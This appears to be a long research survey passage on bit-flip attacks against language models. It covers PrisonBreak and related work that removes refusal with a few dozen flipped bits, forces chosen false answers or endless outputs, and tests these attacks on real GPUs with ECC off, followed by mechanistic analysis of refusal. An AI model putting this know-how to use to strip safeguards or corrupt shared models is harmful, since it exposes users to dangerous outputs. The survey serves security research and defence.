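The researchers attacked five models with 3 to 32 billion weights, using 50 flips in 8-bit versions and 100 in 4-bit versions. They measured accuracy on school mathematics, reading comprehension and trivia, and used another language model, GPT-4o, to rate how natural the answers sounded from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for the 8-bit Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the mathematics test when they removed one term of the objective but still used 50 flips.

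| Objective | Accuracy | Naturalness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 65.7% | 66.0 | 19.5 |
| Both terms | 7.6% | 63.0 | 60.4 |
| Key words only | 0% | 8.5 | 22,000 |
| Perplexity only | 63.1% | 65.2 | 14.1 |

Attacks that flip fifty bits give the clearest evidence that the effect on a model depends on the attack's objective as well as the number of flips. Fifty flips can destroy the model, make its answers wrong but readable, or leave its accuracy almost unchanged while slightly lowering its perplexity. GenBFA, whose objective has no term for readability, reduced both accuracy and naturalness to zero with fifty flips.

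The claim that the attack is hard to notice is weaker. GPT-4o was instructed to ignore facts, logic and coherence when scoring naturalness, and to give 60 to 80 points even to text that was meaningless or had clear grammatical errors, so a score of 63 is compatible with very odd answers. The damaged model named Mauna Kea as the tallest mountain in the world, which could pass for an ordinary mistake, but when asked for the boiling point of water, it replied that it was looking for a simple answer of around three numbers. Naturalness fell further in other cases, such as from 83.8 to 61.2 for the 32-billion-weight QwQ-32B on the mathematics test.

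SilentStriker does not control which wrong answer the model gives. In *TFL*, Guo and colleagues make the model give a chosen false answer to selected questions, such as that William Henry Harrison was the first president of the United States. Their loss rewards flips that make the false answer more likely, counting only its key words. The attacker also supplies related questions that the model should still answer correctly. For each candidate flip, the search weighs progress towards the false answer against damage to performance on MMLU and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

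The attack worked on Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models with fewer than 50 flips, and sometimes with only a few. The search stopped at 50 flips, so this figure doesn't show how many a harder target would need. Guo and colleagues report much less damage to unrelated answers than earlier attacks caused, but this is a low standard, because none of those attacks tried to confine the error to a few questions.

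A false answer can do more harm when software acts on it. According to Zhao and colleagues, researchers have also used targeted flips to interfere with how language-model agents use other programs as tools.

### Answers that never end

Every token a language model produces costs money. Attackers already knew how to write prompts that cause extremely long answers, but they usually have to pay for those answers themselves. *BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead flips bits so that the model gives overlong answers to everyone, and its other customers and its provider pay for them.

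A language model ends an answer by choosing a special end token. BitHydra lowers the probability of this token, summed over all the steps of an answer. It changes only the weights that produce the end token's score, so the scores of all other tokens stay the same. For any two other tokens *i* and *j* with scores *sᵢ* and *sⱼ*, the ratio of their softmax probabilities,

*pᵢ* / *pⱼ* = exp(*sᵢ*) / exp(*sⱼ*),

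does not change either.

Suppose a model has finished its answer, and only three tokens are plausible: the end token with a score of 6, "The" with 3 and "However" with 2. The end token has a probability of 93.6%, "The" 4.7% and "However" 1.7%. If a bit flip lowers the end token's score to −4, its probability drops below 0.1%. "The" rises to 73.1% and "However" to 26.9%, so "The" is still 2.7 times as likely as "However".

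Yan and colleagues tested ten models with 1.5 to 16 billion weights and needed one to four flips for each. In Llama-3-8B, one flip made the answer to every test prompt run to the maximum length the researchers allowed.

They argue that the unchanged ratios protect the quality of the text. This should hold until the answer would normally have ended, because the end token usually has a low probability before then. After that, the model has to continue a finished answer, and the ratios don't ensure that the continuation makes sense. A customer who reads the whole answer would probably notice. The provider's limit on answer length also caps the cost of each query.

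*Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* has a similar goal but targets mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The attack disrupts this routing to trap the model in an endless loop. Attacking the experts themselves may be harder. Xu and colleagues point out that a server short of memory may repeatedly unload and reload experts, which could erase a flip. The router handles every token, so it is more likely to stay in memory.

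### Why preserving behaviour usually takes more flips

The table shows each attack's results on one model, except where a study gives only a range. The language-model studies define success and side effects differently, so their rows can't be ranked against each other.

| Attack | Intended error | Model | Flips | Success | Effect on ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T-BFA*, stealthy | hens labelled as geese | ResNet-18, 8-bit | 27.3 | 100% | accuracy 69.2% to 59.5% |
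| Single-image attack | one image mislabelled | ResNet-18, 8-bit | 7.4 | 100% | accuracy 69.5% to 69.4% |
| Triggered attack | images with a patch mislabelled | ResNet-18, 8-bit | 3.4 | 95.6% | accuracy down 0.05 points |
| ROBBIN | images with a patch mislabelled | ResNet-20, 8-bit, real memory | 70–86 | about 90% | accuracy 90.7% to 85.4% |
| FlipVLA | robot fails when it sees a red mug | two robot models | 68 | 90–100% | task success down at most 1.5 points |
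| SilentStriker | fluent wrong answers | Llama-3.1-8B, 8-bit | 50 | mathematics accuracy 65.7% to 7.6% | naturalness 66.0 to 63.0 |
| TFL | chosen false answers | Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama | under 50 | answer contains the chosen words | less damage than earlier attacks |
| BitHydra | endless answers | Llama-3-8B | 1 | 100% of prompts reach the limit | ratios between other tokens unchanged |

Many different bit flips will ruin a model, because every input passes through the same weights and a large error in one weight can spoil every output. An attacker who wants to preserve normal behaviour has to avoid those flips and combine smaller changes, some of which may only offset the side effects of others.

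Destroying a model's performance is easy by comparison. When Zhao and colleagues flipped 68 random bits in OpenVLA-OFT, the robot could not complete any task, with or without the mug. In 16-bit weights, about four of 68 random flips should hit a top exponent bit, enough to explain the collapse. Language models show the same difference. GenBFA reduced an 8-bit LLaMA3-8B-Instruct to 0% accuracy with three flips, while SilentStriker needed about 20 to cause a large drop in the similar Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. However, SilentStriker flips bits in groups of ten, so its count may be higher than necessary.

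An attack with a more specific goal sometimes needs fewer flips. In one test of T-BFA on an 8-bit ResNet-20, the stealthy attack took 3.6 flips and the version that ignored other classes took 4.4, though this may be because the stealthy attack stopped at a success rate of 99.2% and the other at 100%. In another test on the same network, sending every image to one class took four flips, while the original progressive bit search took 28 to reduce accuracy to the same level, about 10%. The original search was evidently far from finding the smallest set of flips that could do this damage. But on ResNet-18 with ImageNet, the targeted attack took 32.6 flips and the original search took a median of 13, so choosing a target class does not reliably reduce the number of flips.

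The single-image attack is a more important exception. It took 7.4 flips on average in an 8-bit ResNet-18 and left accuracy almost unchanged, while Rakin and colleagues needed 13 to ruin the same kind of network. BitHydra needed no more than four flips in any model. Both attacks change an output that depends on a small, separate group of weights: those for two classes in the classifier, and those for the end token in the language model. Flipping bits in these weights has little effect on anything else, so preserving normal behaviour takes almost no extra flips.

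A model has no such separate group of weights for giving correct answers in general, which may be why SilentStriker needs many more flips than BitHydra. The robot models also had no separate response to a red mug that could stop the robot, and FlipVLA used 60 of its 68 flips to create one.

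## Removing refusal from aligned models: what the experiments found

An attacker can remove refusal from an aligned language model without ruining its other behaviour. Pre-training on huge amounts of text leaves a model able to write about almost anything, including how to hurt people. Alignment training then adjusts the weights so that the model answers helpfully and refuses harmful requests, but it does not reliably erase the harmful knowledge, so the attacker only has to stop the model from refusing.

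People usually get around refusal with jailbreak prompts, which are worded so that the model answers anyway. Every request needs the special wording, and a filter may catch it. A flipped bit in the model's weights affects plainly worded requests from every user, and the model's owner has little reason to reload it if it still handles ordinary questions well.

### Ten models and at most 25 flips

Coalson and colleagues were the first to remove refusal with bit flips. They posted *PRISONBREAK* in December 2024, and the current version covers ten open models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, from the Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3, Tulu 3 and Qwen2 families. In the main experiments, they simulated flips in FP16 weights and assumed a white-box attacker who could flip any bit.

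The method extends progressive bit search by testing promising flips on ordinary requests and rejecting those that would damage the model's normal answers too much.

Coalson and colleagues sent each model 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The attack success rate is the share of answers that the benchmark's classifier labels harmful. They also measured each model's ordinary ability on shortened versions of standard tests.

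Flipping between 5 and 25 bits in each model raised the average success rate from 9.1% to 89.6%. Rates for the altered models ranged from 80.5% to 98.1%. The paper's title refers to fewer than 25 flips, but three of the ten models took exactly 25.

The first flips usually matter most. In Llama-2-7B, ten flips raised the success rate from 1.3% to 62.9%, and another fifteen raised it to 86.8%. One version of Vicuna needed only five flips, and additional flips did not help. Coalson and colleagues attribute such differences to how much alignment training each model had.

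Accuracy on the ordinary tests fell by 2.3 points on average, from 61.6%. School mathematics fell most, by 5.6 points on average and by 12 in Llama-2-13B, while general knowledge (MMLU) fell by only 0.8. Coalson and colleagues suggest that mathematics fell most because the requests they used to check for damage contained few mathematics problems. An owner trying to detect this attack would therefore do better to monitor mathematics than general knowledge. The shortened tests are noisy, so the average is more reliable than the result for any one model and test. Llama-2-7B's score on one test, for example, rose by 2.6 points after the attack, which is unlikely to be a real improvement.

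### Compared with prompts and weight editing

Coalson and colleagues compared their method with three other ways of removing refusal. The table shows averages over the ten models.

| Method | What it changes | Success rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | nothing | 9.1% | none |
| Prompt-based attack | the request | 51.9% | none |
| Older bit-flip attack, adapted | 11 weights | 67.3% | −15.5 points |
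| Direct weight editing | 4.6 billion weights | 79.8% | −0.2 points |
| PrisonBreak | 18 weights | 89.6% | −2.3 points |

The older attack is progressive bit search with a new goal but no check on ordinary answers. In Llama-3-70B, its two bit flips lowered accuracy by 40 points, yet its success rate was only 46%. The check probably explains much of PrisonBreak's advantage in accuracy, but the comparison removed several features of the method at once, so it cannot show how much each one contributes.

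The prompt-based attack, GCG, appends a computed string to the request. Coalson and colleagues used the same string for every request to match the bit-flip attack, in which one set of flips has to work for all requests. An attacker who tailored the string to each request might do better, so 51.9% is not an upper limit for prompt attacks in general.

Direct weight editing suppresses refusal by slightly changing a large share of the model's weights, which hardly affects accuracy. An attacker could never make these billions of changes through individual memory faults, but could make them after gaining write access to all of GPU memory, as in *GPUBreach* (2026).

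### What the success rate counts

Some damaged models agreed to a request and then repeated a phrase over and over. Such answers neither refuse nor help, so they don't fit a classifier that can only label answers as harmful or harmless. Coalson and colleagues found that HarmBench's classifier often labelled them as harmful, probably because the model had not explicitly refused.

This happened mostly with the older attack, so its success rate of 67.3% is probably too high. On Llama-3-8B, that attack scored higher than PrisonBreak, 89.3% to 86.8%, although its answers were worse and the model lost 12 points of accuracy. Coalson and colleagues read samples of PrisonBreak's answers and found that even the few repetitive ones also contained harmful content. They give no count, so it is unclear how far PrisonBreak's 89.6% average overstates the share of truly harmful answers.

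The choice of classifier can matter even more than this. In *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks*, Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2025) used three automatic judges to label the same answers. For an unaltered Llama-3-8B in an 8-bit format, two judges labelled fewer than 4% of the answers as harmful and the third labelled 59.7%. After 13 flips in a 4-bit version of the model, the three judges' figures were 35.2%, 52.2% and 73.0%. Zahran and colleagues chose the points where one judge's score first passed 70% or, if it never did, where it peaked, which makes the disagreement look somewhat larger than it usually is. Still, success rates from studies with different judges are not comparable.

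*FATCAT* sorts answers into refused, unsafe and other, where "other" covers vague, evasive, off-topic and garbled text. In one of its tests on Llama 3.2 1B, a hardware fault reduced refusals from 98 out of 100 to between 23 and 35, but only 32 to 38 answers were unsafe. About half of the answers that were not refusals contained no specific harmful content. The proportion may differ for PrisonBreak, which checks that the model still answers well. Answers labeled "unsafe" may also give incorrect advice.

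### Flips on a real graphics card

Coalson and colleagues also tested their attack with real Rowhammer flips on an RTX A6000, the workstation card used in *GPUHammer*. ECC was off, and the attacker and victim took turns on the GPU. They assumed that the server moves idle models out of GPU memory when it needs the space.

The ECC condition is not artificial. *GPUBreach* reports that two cloud providers rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

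The researchers tested one model from each family. The table compares the results with those from the simulation.

| Model | Flips, simulated and real | Success, simulated and real | Change in accuracy, simulated and real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B v1.3 | 5, 19 | 94.3%, 91.2% | −1.3, −2.5 points |
| Llama-2-13B | 18, 20 | 85.5%, 77.4% | −4.2, −2.8 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 20, 25 | 86.8%, 70.4% | +0.1, −6.0 points |
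| Tulu-3-8B | 13, 20 | 86.8%, 81.1% | −1.0, −2.7 points |
| Qwen2-7B | 25, 24 | 93.1%, 69.2% | −1.0, −2.4 points |

For these five models, the average success rate fell from 89.3% in simulation to 77.9% on the card, and the average loss of accuracy rose from 1.5 to 3.3 points. Coalson and colleagues put the extra loss at about one point, but they compare the five models on the card with all ten in the simulation rather than the same five. The attack works less well on real memory than in simulation, but the difference is too small to protect a model.

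The card had only ten known weak cells, and two were useful for this attack. The attacker produced all the flips by reusing those two cells on different weights. An attacker can therefore make two dozen chosen flips on a card with very few weak cells, at least if the model is floating-point and the server meets the other conditions.

### Refusal in quantised models

Storing the weights as integers makes refusal harder to remove. In an 8-bit version of Vicuna-7B, PrisonBreak reached a success rate of 36.5%, compared with at least 89.3% in each of three floating-point formats.

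Zahran and colleagues studied this in more detail in July 2025. They attacked Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-4-mini in FP16, INT8, INT4 and FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format with 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits. They flipped up to 150 bits in each model, all in software. The table shows success rates measured with HarmBench's classifier. Before the attack, the rates were between 3.8% and 17.6%.

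| Format | Llama-3.2-3B, after 25 and 150 flips | Llama-3-8B, after 25 and 150 flips | Phi-4-mini, after 25 and 150 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 86.8%, 84.9% | 79.2%, 93.1% | 91.8%, 86.8% |
| INT4 | 84.3%, 84.9% | 41.5%, 84.9% | 80.5%, 81.1% |
| INT8 | 51.6%, 86.2% | 25.8%, 74.2% | 32.1%, 79.9% |
| FP8 | 13.2%, 57.2% | 3.1%, 1.3% | 17.0%, 66.7% |

Zahran and colleagues' FP16 results support PrisonBreak's findings. For PrisonBreak, Coalson and colleagues used HarmBench requests both to choose which bits to flip and to test the attack, which could have inflated its success rate. Zahran and colleagues chose bits using requests from a different benchmark and still reached success rates of 79% to 92% on HarmBench after 25 flips.

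INT8 mainly raises the number of flips an attacker needs. After 150 flips, the attack's success rate on the INT8 models was between 74% and 86%. FP8 was the most resistant format, and the attack on Llama-3-8B in FP8 failed completely. According to the paper's abstract, success was below 50% for INT8 after 25 flips and below 65% for FP8 after 150, but one result for each format is slightly above the stated limit.

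FP8's resistance is surprising because it also has exponent bits, and flips in those bits make FP16 so fragile. The resistance may be partly due to quantisation, which scales each channel of weights to fill the format's range. A flip then cannot produce a finite weight much larger than the channel's largest, much as with an integer format. This does not explain why FP8 did better than INT8.

The INT4 results are also hard to explain. *AttentionBreaker* found that lower precision made a model harder to ruin, but here the 4-bit models lost their refusals sooner than the 8-bit ones. The size of the worst flip cannot explain this, since it moves a weight by half its range in both formats. Lower precision may protect a model against attacks that ruin it but not against attacks that remove its refusals.

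Zahran and colleagues measured harmful answers but not general ability, so it is unclear how well the models still worked after 150 flips. If the classifier mistook nonsense for harm, the reported success rates would be too high. The results also depended on which requests guided the search. Across four sets of requests, the best success rate within 25 flips varied by 8 percentage points for Llama-3.2-3B in FP16 and by 20 for Phi-4-mini. The gap between FP8 and FP16 is much larger than this variation, but it was measured with only one search method, and a better method might succeed where this one failed.

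Zahran and colleagues also ran an attack that could change a whole weight at each step instead of one bit. After 25 steps on the FP16 models, it had changed between 184 and 213 bits and reached success rates of 84% to 89%. The attack limited to one bit per weight did about as well with 25 flips.

### Whether the damage survives conversion

Providers often convert a model from FP16 to a smaller format before running it. Zahran and colleagues therefore made 150 flips in two FP16 models and then quantised the altered models.

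| Model | FP16 | Converted to FP8 | Converted to INT8 | Converted to INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.9% | 83.6% | 84.3% | 39.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 86.8% | 86.8% | 89.3% | 62.3% |

Converting the models to 8 bits left the attack almost fully effective, even in FP8, the format that was hardest to attack directly. Converting them to INT4 removed part of the effect, probably because INT4 rounds so coarsely, but both models still gave far more harmful answers than before the attack. A quantised model is therefore safer only if nobody altered the weights before the conversion.

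The altered weights survive quantisation in rounded form, but the bit positions do not carry over because the same weight has a different bit pattern in each format. An attacker who wanted the same effect in an already quantised model would need a new and possibly longer list of flips.

### Later tests

*FATCAT*, the main test of refusal since then, used a different kind of attack. An attacker with physical access to a small Nvidia computer, of the kind that controls robots, disturbs the computer's memory with electromagnetic pulses. The tests covered two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B.

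A single pulse while the weights were loading could corrupt one scale in an FP8 model and disable part of a layer. In Gemma, this reduced refusals from 93 to 47 out of 100 and led to 50 unsafe answers, with no loss on MMLU. But the unaltered model scored only 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so its score had little room to fall.

Pulses during inference leave the stored weights intact, so they are not bit-flip attacks in the strict sense. Within 50 attempts, 97% of the requests to Llama produced at least one unsafe answer on the smaller of two computers, and 34% did on the larger. These rates are not comparable to PrisonBreak's, which count one answer per request.

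The related study *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) includes a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but its attack steers an agent's actions and does not try to remove refusal.

No published study seems to have tested whether bit flips remove refusal from a reasoning model, or from any model released in 2026. The newest model in the tests described here, Gemma 3, came out in early 2025. Older results may not carry over to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In early trials of PrisonBreak, some damaged models agreed to a request and then refused it. Reasoning models have more opportunity to reverse themselves like this, but flips chosen for a reasoning model could also alter its reasoning.

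### Why closed weights make the attack harder

Both Coalson et al. and Zahran et al. assume the attacker has a complete copy of the model to search in private. If the weights are secret, the attacker would have to try flips on the running service. Many wrong flips would have no visible effect, and some would ruin the model, leading the owner to reload it and undo any progress. *FATCAT* acknowledges that its attacker would also have to find targets in a closed model by trial on the device, but does not test this.

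An attacker can start with less knowledge of the victim model. The method of Almalky and colleagues requires only a public model with the same architecture, but they tested attacks that ruin a model or force a chosen answer, not attacks on refusal. Developers who keep their weights secret often keep the architecture secret too. Coalson and colleagues found that flips chosen for one model can partly work on a closely related model, which is a risk for companies that privately fine-tune an open model. They also point out that an attacker might first steal the weights by other means.

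Open weights make the attack easier but less useful. As *FATCAT* notes, anyone who has the weights can remove refusal from their own copy without any memory faults. An attacker who only wants harmful answers therefore doesn't need to attack someone else's copy. The attack makes more sense against a model that other people rely on, such as a public chatbot that would start giving its users harmful answers, or a robot that is supposed to refuse dangerous commands.

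## Why so few bits can undo refusal

A handful of bit flips can ruin a language model altogether, so it is not surprising that a couple of dozen can change how it responds to harmful requests. It is harder to explain why refusal can disappear while most of the model's other abilities survive. In 2024, before anyone had attacked refusal with bit flips, separate research teams linked it to a single direction in a model's activations, to a small share of its weights, and to the first few tokens of its answers. Later work has confirmed parts of these findings and corrected others, but none of the 2024 findings directly predicts how many bits an attacker has to flip.

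### A direction in the activations

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues took the difference between the average vector for harmful requests and the average for harmless ones, and called it the refusal direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), removing this direction from the activations stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

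Later tests support the main result. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, repeated the test on seven models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights. With the direction removed, the models gave coherent answers to 93.1% of harmful requests on average and lost only 0.3 points on MMLU. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that removing the direction made the model less likely to refuse open-ended questions about dangerous knowledge, but hardly changed its chance of picking the right answer when the questions were multiple choice. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, used a similar method to remove most refusals from a model with 320 billion weights, though it still refused some requests about violence, sexual content and hate.

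Later work found more than one direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested, and any direction inside a cone controlled refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to 0. Yet adding any of these directions had much the same effect: the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. Refusal therefore seems to have a common core with variations for different topics.

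A model can also recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it, because recognition is partly separate from refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that activations at the end of the user's request reflect whether it is harmful, while activations at the formatting markers that follow reflect whether the model will refuse. Removing those markers lowered Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

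### Sparse weights and single neurons

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights behind refusal in two Llama 2 chat models. They scored every weight for its importance to refusals and to ordinary answers, then selected the roughly 3% that mattered only for refusals. When they set these weights to zero, the share of harmful requests that the models did not refuse rose from 0 to over 90%, with little effect on ordinary tasks.

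Three percent of the weights is a small share of the network, but in a model with 7 billion weights it is still about 200 million, whereas PrisonBreak changed at most 25. Sparsity alone cannot explain such a small number. The explanation must also include the size of each change, because setting a weight to zero only removes its contribution, while flipping a high exponent bit can make that contribution hundreds or thousands of times larger.

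It is also doubtful that there is one fixed set of refusal weights. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) ran several published methods for finding such weights on ten different sets of harmful requests. They measured overlap as the number of weights a method selected all ten times, divided by the number it selected at least once. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Wei and colleagues had also studied.

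| What the method selects | Overlap | Overlap without weights important for ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single weights, by effect on the loss | 0.29–0.42 | 0.17–0.24 |
| Single weights, by effect on the layer's output | 0.57–0.72 | 0.27–0.35 |
| Whole rows or columns of weights | 0.62 | 0.16 |

Li and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot reliably find a stable safety region. Their results also allow a milder conclusion, because ten random selections of 1% of the weights would share almost no weights. Some weights do seem to matter for refusing many kinds of requests, but a large share of these weights also supports ordinary answers.

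Experiments that damage a single layer support the idea that refusal depends more on some parts of a network than on others. In *FATCAT*, disabling the feed-forward part of one layer in Llama 3.2 1B removed most refusals and lowered the model's MMLU score by one point. Doing the same to the layer before it left 63 to 72 of the original 98 refusals and lowered the score by about four points. In Gemma 3 1B, disabling part of one layer lowered the MMLU score by nine points but left 82 of 93 refusals. Refusal and general ability can therefore fail separately, at least in these two very small models.

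When Kazemi and colleagues held a single neuron's output at a fixed value, their seven models answered 91.7% of harmful requests on average, nearly as many as when they removed the whole refusal direction. This lowered MMLU scores by 8.8 points. Adjusting the value to each request lowered them by only 0.6 points and worked almost as well.

The experiment shows that one neuron can block refusal, but the fixed value can be far outside the neuron's normal range, so it doesn't show that refusal normally depends on that neuron alone. The chosen neurons still carry relevant information. The one in Llama-3.1-8B detected 95.0% of the harmful prompts in a standard test, compared with 83.4% for a dedicated safety classifier, although it raised more false alarms. Kazemi and colleagues changed activations, not stored bits, so it is still unclear whether a memory fault could have the same effect.

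They also examined four Qwen3 models before alignment training and found that the same neurons already responded differently to harmful and harmless requests. Alignment training may therefore mostly connect an existing signal to refusal, in which case an attacker only needs to disturb that connection.

These results all come from particular models, and the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against assuming that the locations are the same in other models. It also points out that finding some refusal behaviour in one part of a model does not show that safety as a whole is an add-on.

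### The first few tokens

Alignment training can also be shallow, meaning it mainly changes how an answer begins. Qi and colleagues reported this in 2024, and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests it happens because a language model tends to continue an answer the way it started. Once training has made the model begin with a refusal, the rest follows with little further change.

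Researchers measure this by comparing the aligned model with the original at each position in the answer. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *p*(*t*) log(*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*)),

where *p*(*t*) and *q*(*t*) are the probabilities that the aligned and the original model give to token *t*, and the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero where the two models make identical predictions. In a shallowly aligned model, it is large for the first few tokens and small afterwards.

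If refusal depends mostly on how an answer begins, a few small changes can have a sudden effect. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of beginning with a refusal and a 1% chance of beginning to comply. The score for refusing exceeds the score for complying by the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6. If each flip reduces this lead by 0.8, the probability of complying rises to 10% after three flips, 55% after six and 93% after nine.

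Real attacks show similar jumps. In PrisonBreak's attack on Llama-2-7B, the success rate rose sharply at the sixth flip. Zahran and colleagues' attack on Llama-3-8B in FP16 succeeded 13.2% of the time after ten flips and 69.8% after fifteen. Such jumps fit the shallow account, but they would also occur in any system where a gradual change eventually switches it from one response to another.

Other evidence counts against a purely shallow account of refusal. In early PrisonBreak trials, some models agreed and then refused, so at least part of refusal does not depend on the opening words. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of harmfulness become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. These signs are strongest when researchers insert the marker that normally introduces the model's turn.

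Shallowness is also avoidable. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained models to reason about safety and measured a divergence that stayed high throughout their responses to safety-related requests but low on general ones. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the divergence was spread over the tokens in which the model assesses the request, and peaked near the point where it decides how to respond. No published study seems to have tested whether these models are harder to attack with bit flips. Spreading the divergence over more tokens might force an attacker to make more changes, or a few flips might still disturb the weights that all those tokens share.

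### What PrisonBreak leaves intact

Bit flips might work by weakening the refusal direction. Coalson and colleagues tested this hypothesis in Vicuna-13B v1.5. They computed the direction in the undamaged model and measured its cosine similarity to the activations for harmful requests at every layer.

The prompt-based attack lowered the similarity, and direct weight editing, which deletes the refusal direction, reduced it to zero. After PrisonBreak's flips, the similarity stayed close to that of the undamaged model, even though the attack succeeded 90.6% of the time on this model. The flips evidently did not work simply by suppressing that direction.

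Coalson and colleagues suggest that the flips may instead strengthen activations associated with answering. This is a conjecture, since they did not identify such activations or test what happens without them, but geometry shows that it is possible. Suppose an activation has length 10 and a component of 3 along the refusal direction, so their cosine similarity is 0.30. If the flips add a component of 3 at right angles to both, the length grows to about 10.4 and the similarity falls only to 0.29. A signal for answering could therefore be as strong as the refusal signal and barely change the similarity.

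The intact direction has other possible explanations. Refusal can depend on several directions, so the flips may have suppressed one that Coalson and colleagues did not measure. They also describe the activations as those of the last token of each request, which could mean the last token of the request itself or a formatting marker after it. If the token belongs to the request, the direction may reflect whether the model recognises harm rather than whether it will refuse. Their interpretation is better supported if the token is a formatting marker.

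A second analysis used Qwen2-7B and compressed the activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests into a two-dimensional map. After the bit-flip attack, the last layer's activations for harmless requests stayed in the same area as in the undamaged model, while those for harmful requests formed a new group. After direct weight editing, most harmful requests were instead near the harmless ones. This supports the claim that the two attacks work differently, but in a middle layer their harmful groups were close together, so the attacks may have partly similar effects that diverge in later layers. Distances on such maps are only approximate.

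A causal test would be more informative than either measurement. Researchers could identify what the flips add to the activations, subtract it while the damaged model runs, and see whether refusals return. They would need to repeat the test on several models, because each of the two published analyses covers only one.

### Does more alignment training help?

Coalson and colleagues conclude that undoing refusal takes fewer bit flips in models with weaker alignment training. They group models by alignment method. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards the kinds of answers people prefer, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives their results for all ten models.

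| Model | Alignment training | Flips | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B v1.3 | SFT | 5 | 94.3% |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | SFT | 12 | 93.1% |
| Vicuna-13B v1.5 | SFT | 20 | 90.6% |
| Tulu-3-8B | SFT, DPO | 13 | 86.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | SFT, RLHF | 25 | 86.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | SFT, RLHF | 18 | 85.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | SFT, RLHF, DPO | 20 | 86.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | SFT, RLHF, DPO | 18 | 98.1% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | SFT, RLHF, DPO | 25 | 80.5% |
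| Qwen2-7B | SFT, RLHF, DPO | 25 | 93.1% |

The three models with only SFT took 12.3 flips on average, and the other seven took 20.6. This is suggestive but weak evidence that the alignment method matters. If it made no difference, three models picked at random from the ten would average 12.3 flips or fewer about 6% of the time (7 of 120 possible combinations). The evidence is weaker still because all three SFT models are versions of Vicuna and may share other weaknesses.

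The ranges also overlap. Tulu-3-8B, which was also trained with DPO, took only one more flip than Vicuna-7B v1.5, and Vicuna-13B took as many as Llama-3-8B. The two 7B versions of Vicuna had the same type of alignment training but took 5 and 12 flips, so something else must have caused that difference.

The best comparison in the table is between Vicuna v1.5 and Llama 2, which started from the same pre-trained models. At 7 billion weights, Vicuna took 12 flips and Llama 2 took 25, which fits the claim. At 13 billion, Vicuna took 20 and Llama 2 took 18. This second result doesn't support the claim, but it doesn't quite contradict it either, because the attack on Llama 2 also ended at a lower success rate.

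Flip counts depend heavily on when the attack stops. Three runs used all 25 flips the researchers allowed, and a higher limit might have revealed a larger difference between the groups. But the last five flips in Llama-2-7B raised the attack's success rate by only about five points, so a slightly lower target would have cut its count from 25 to about 20. Zahran and colleagues reached their 70% threshold with 13 flips for Llama-3-8B in FP16, compared with 20 in PrisonBreak, and with 9 for Llama-3.2-3B and 11 for Phi-4-mini. Their results also varied with the requests that guided the search. Because counts vary this much, one count per model cannot establish a difference of a few flips.

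### Transfer between related models

Coalson and colleagues also chose flips on one model and made them at the same positions in another to test how much of the weakness related models share. The table also gives each target's success rate before any attack, which is important for interpreting the lower results.

| Flips chosen on | Tested on | What the models share | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
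| Tulu-3-8B after SFT only | Tulu-3-8B | everything except later alignment training | 8.2% | 70.4% |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | Llama-2-7B | architecture and pre-training | 1.3% | 49.1% |
| Vicuna-7B v1.3 | Vicuna-7B v1.5 | architecture | 18.2% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Qwen2-7B | similar training, but different sizes | 13.8% | 16.4% |

The last two attacks essentially failed. On the 159 test requests, the transferred flips produced only two more harmful answers in Vicuna v1.5 and four more in Qwen2-7B. A shared architecture is therefore not enough for flips to transfer if the two models had different pre-training.

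The successful transfer between Vicuna and Llama 2 is more surprising, because different organisations trained them to refuse in different ways. Their common starting point seems to matter more than this later training. This would make sense if models acquire the signals behind refusal during pre-training, as the results from the four Qwen3 models suggest.

For Tulu, flips chosen before the extra alignment training were 81% as successful as flips chosen for the finished model. The extra training may have made refusal somewhat harder to remove, but it did not move refusal to a substantially different set of weights.

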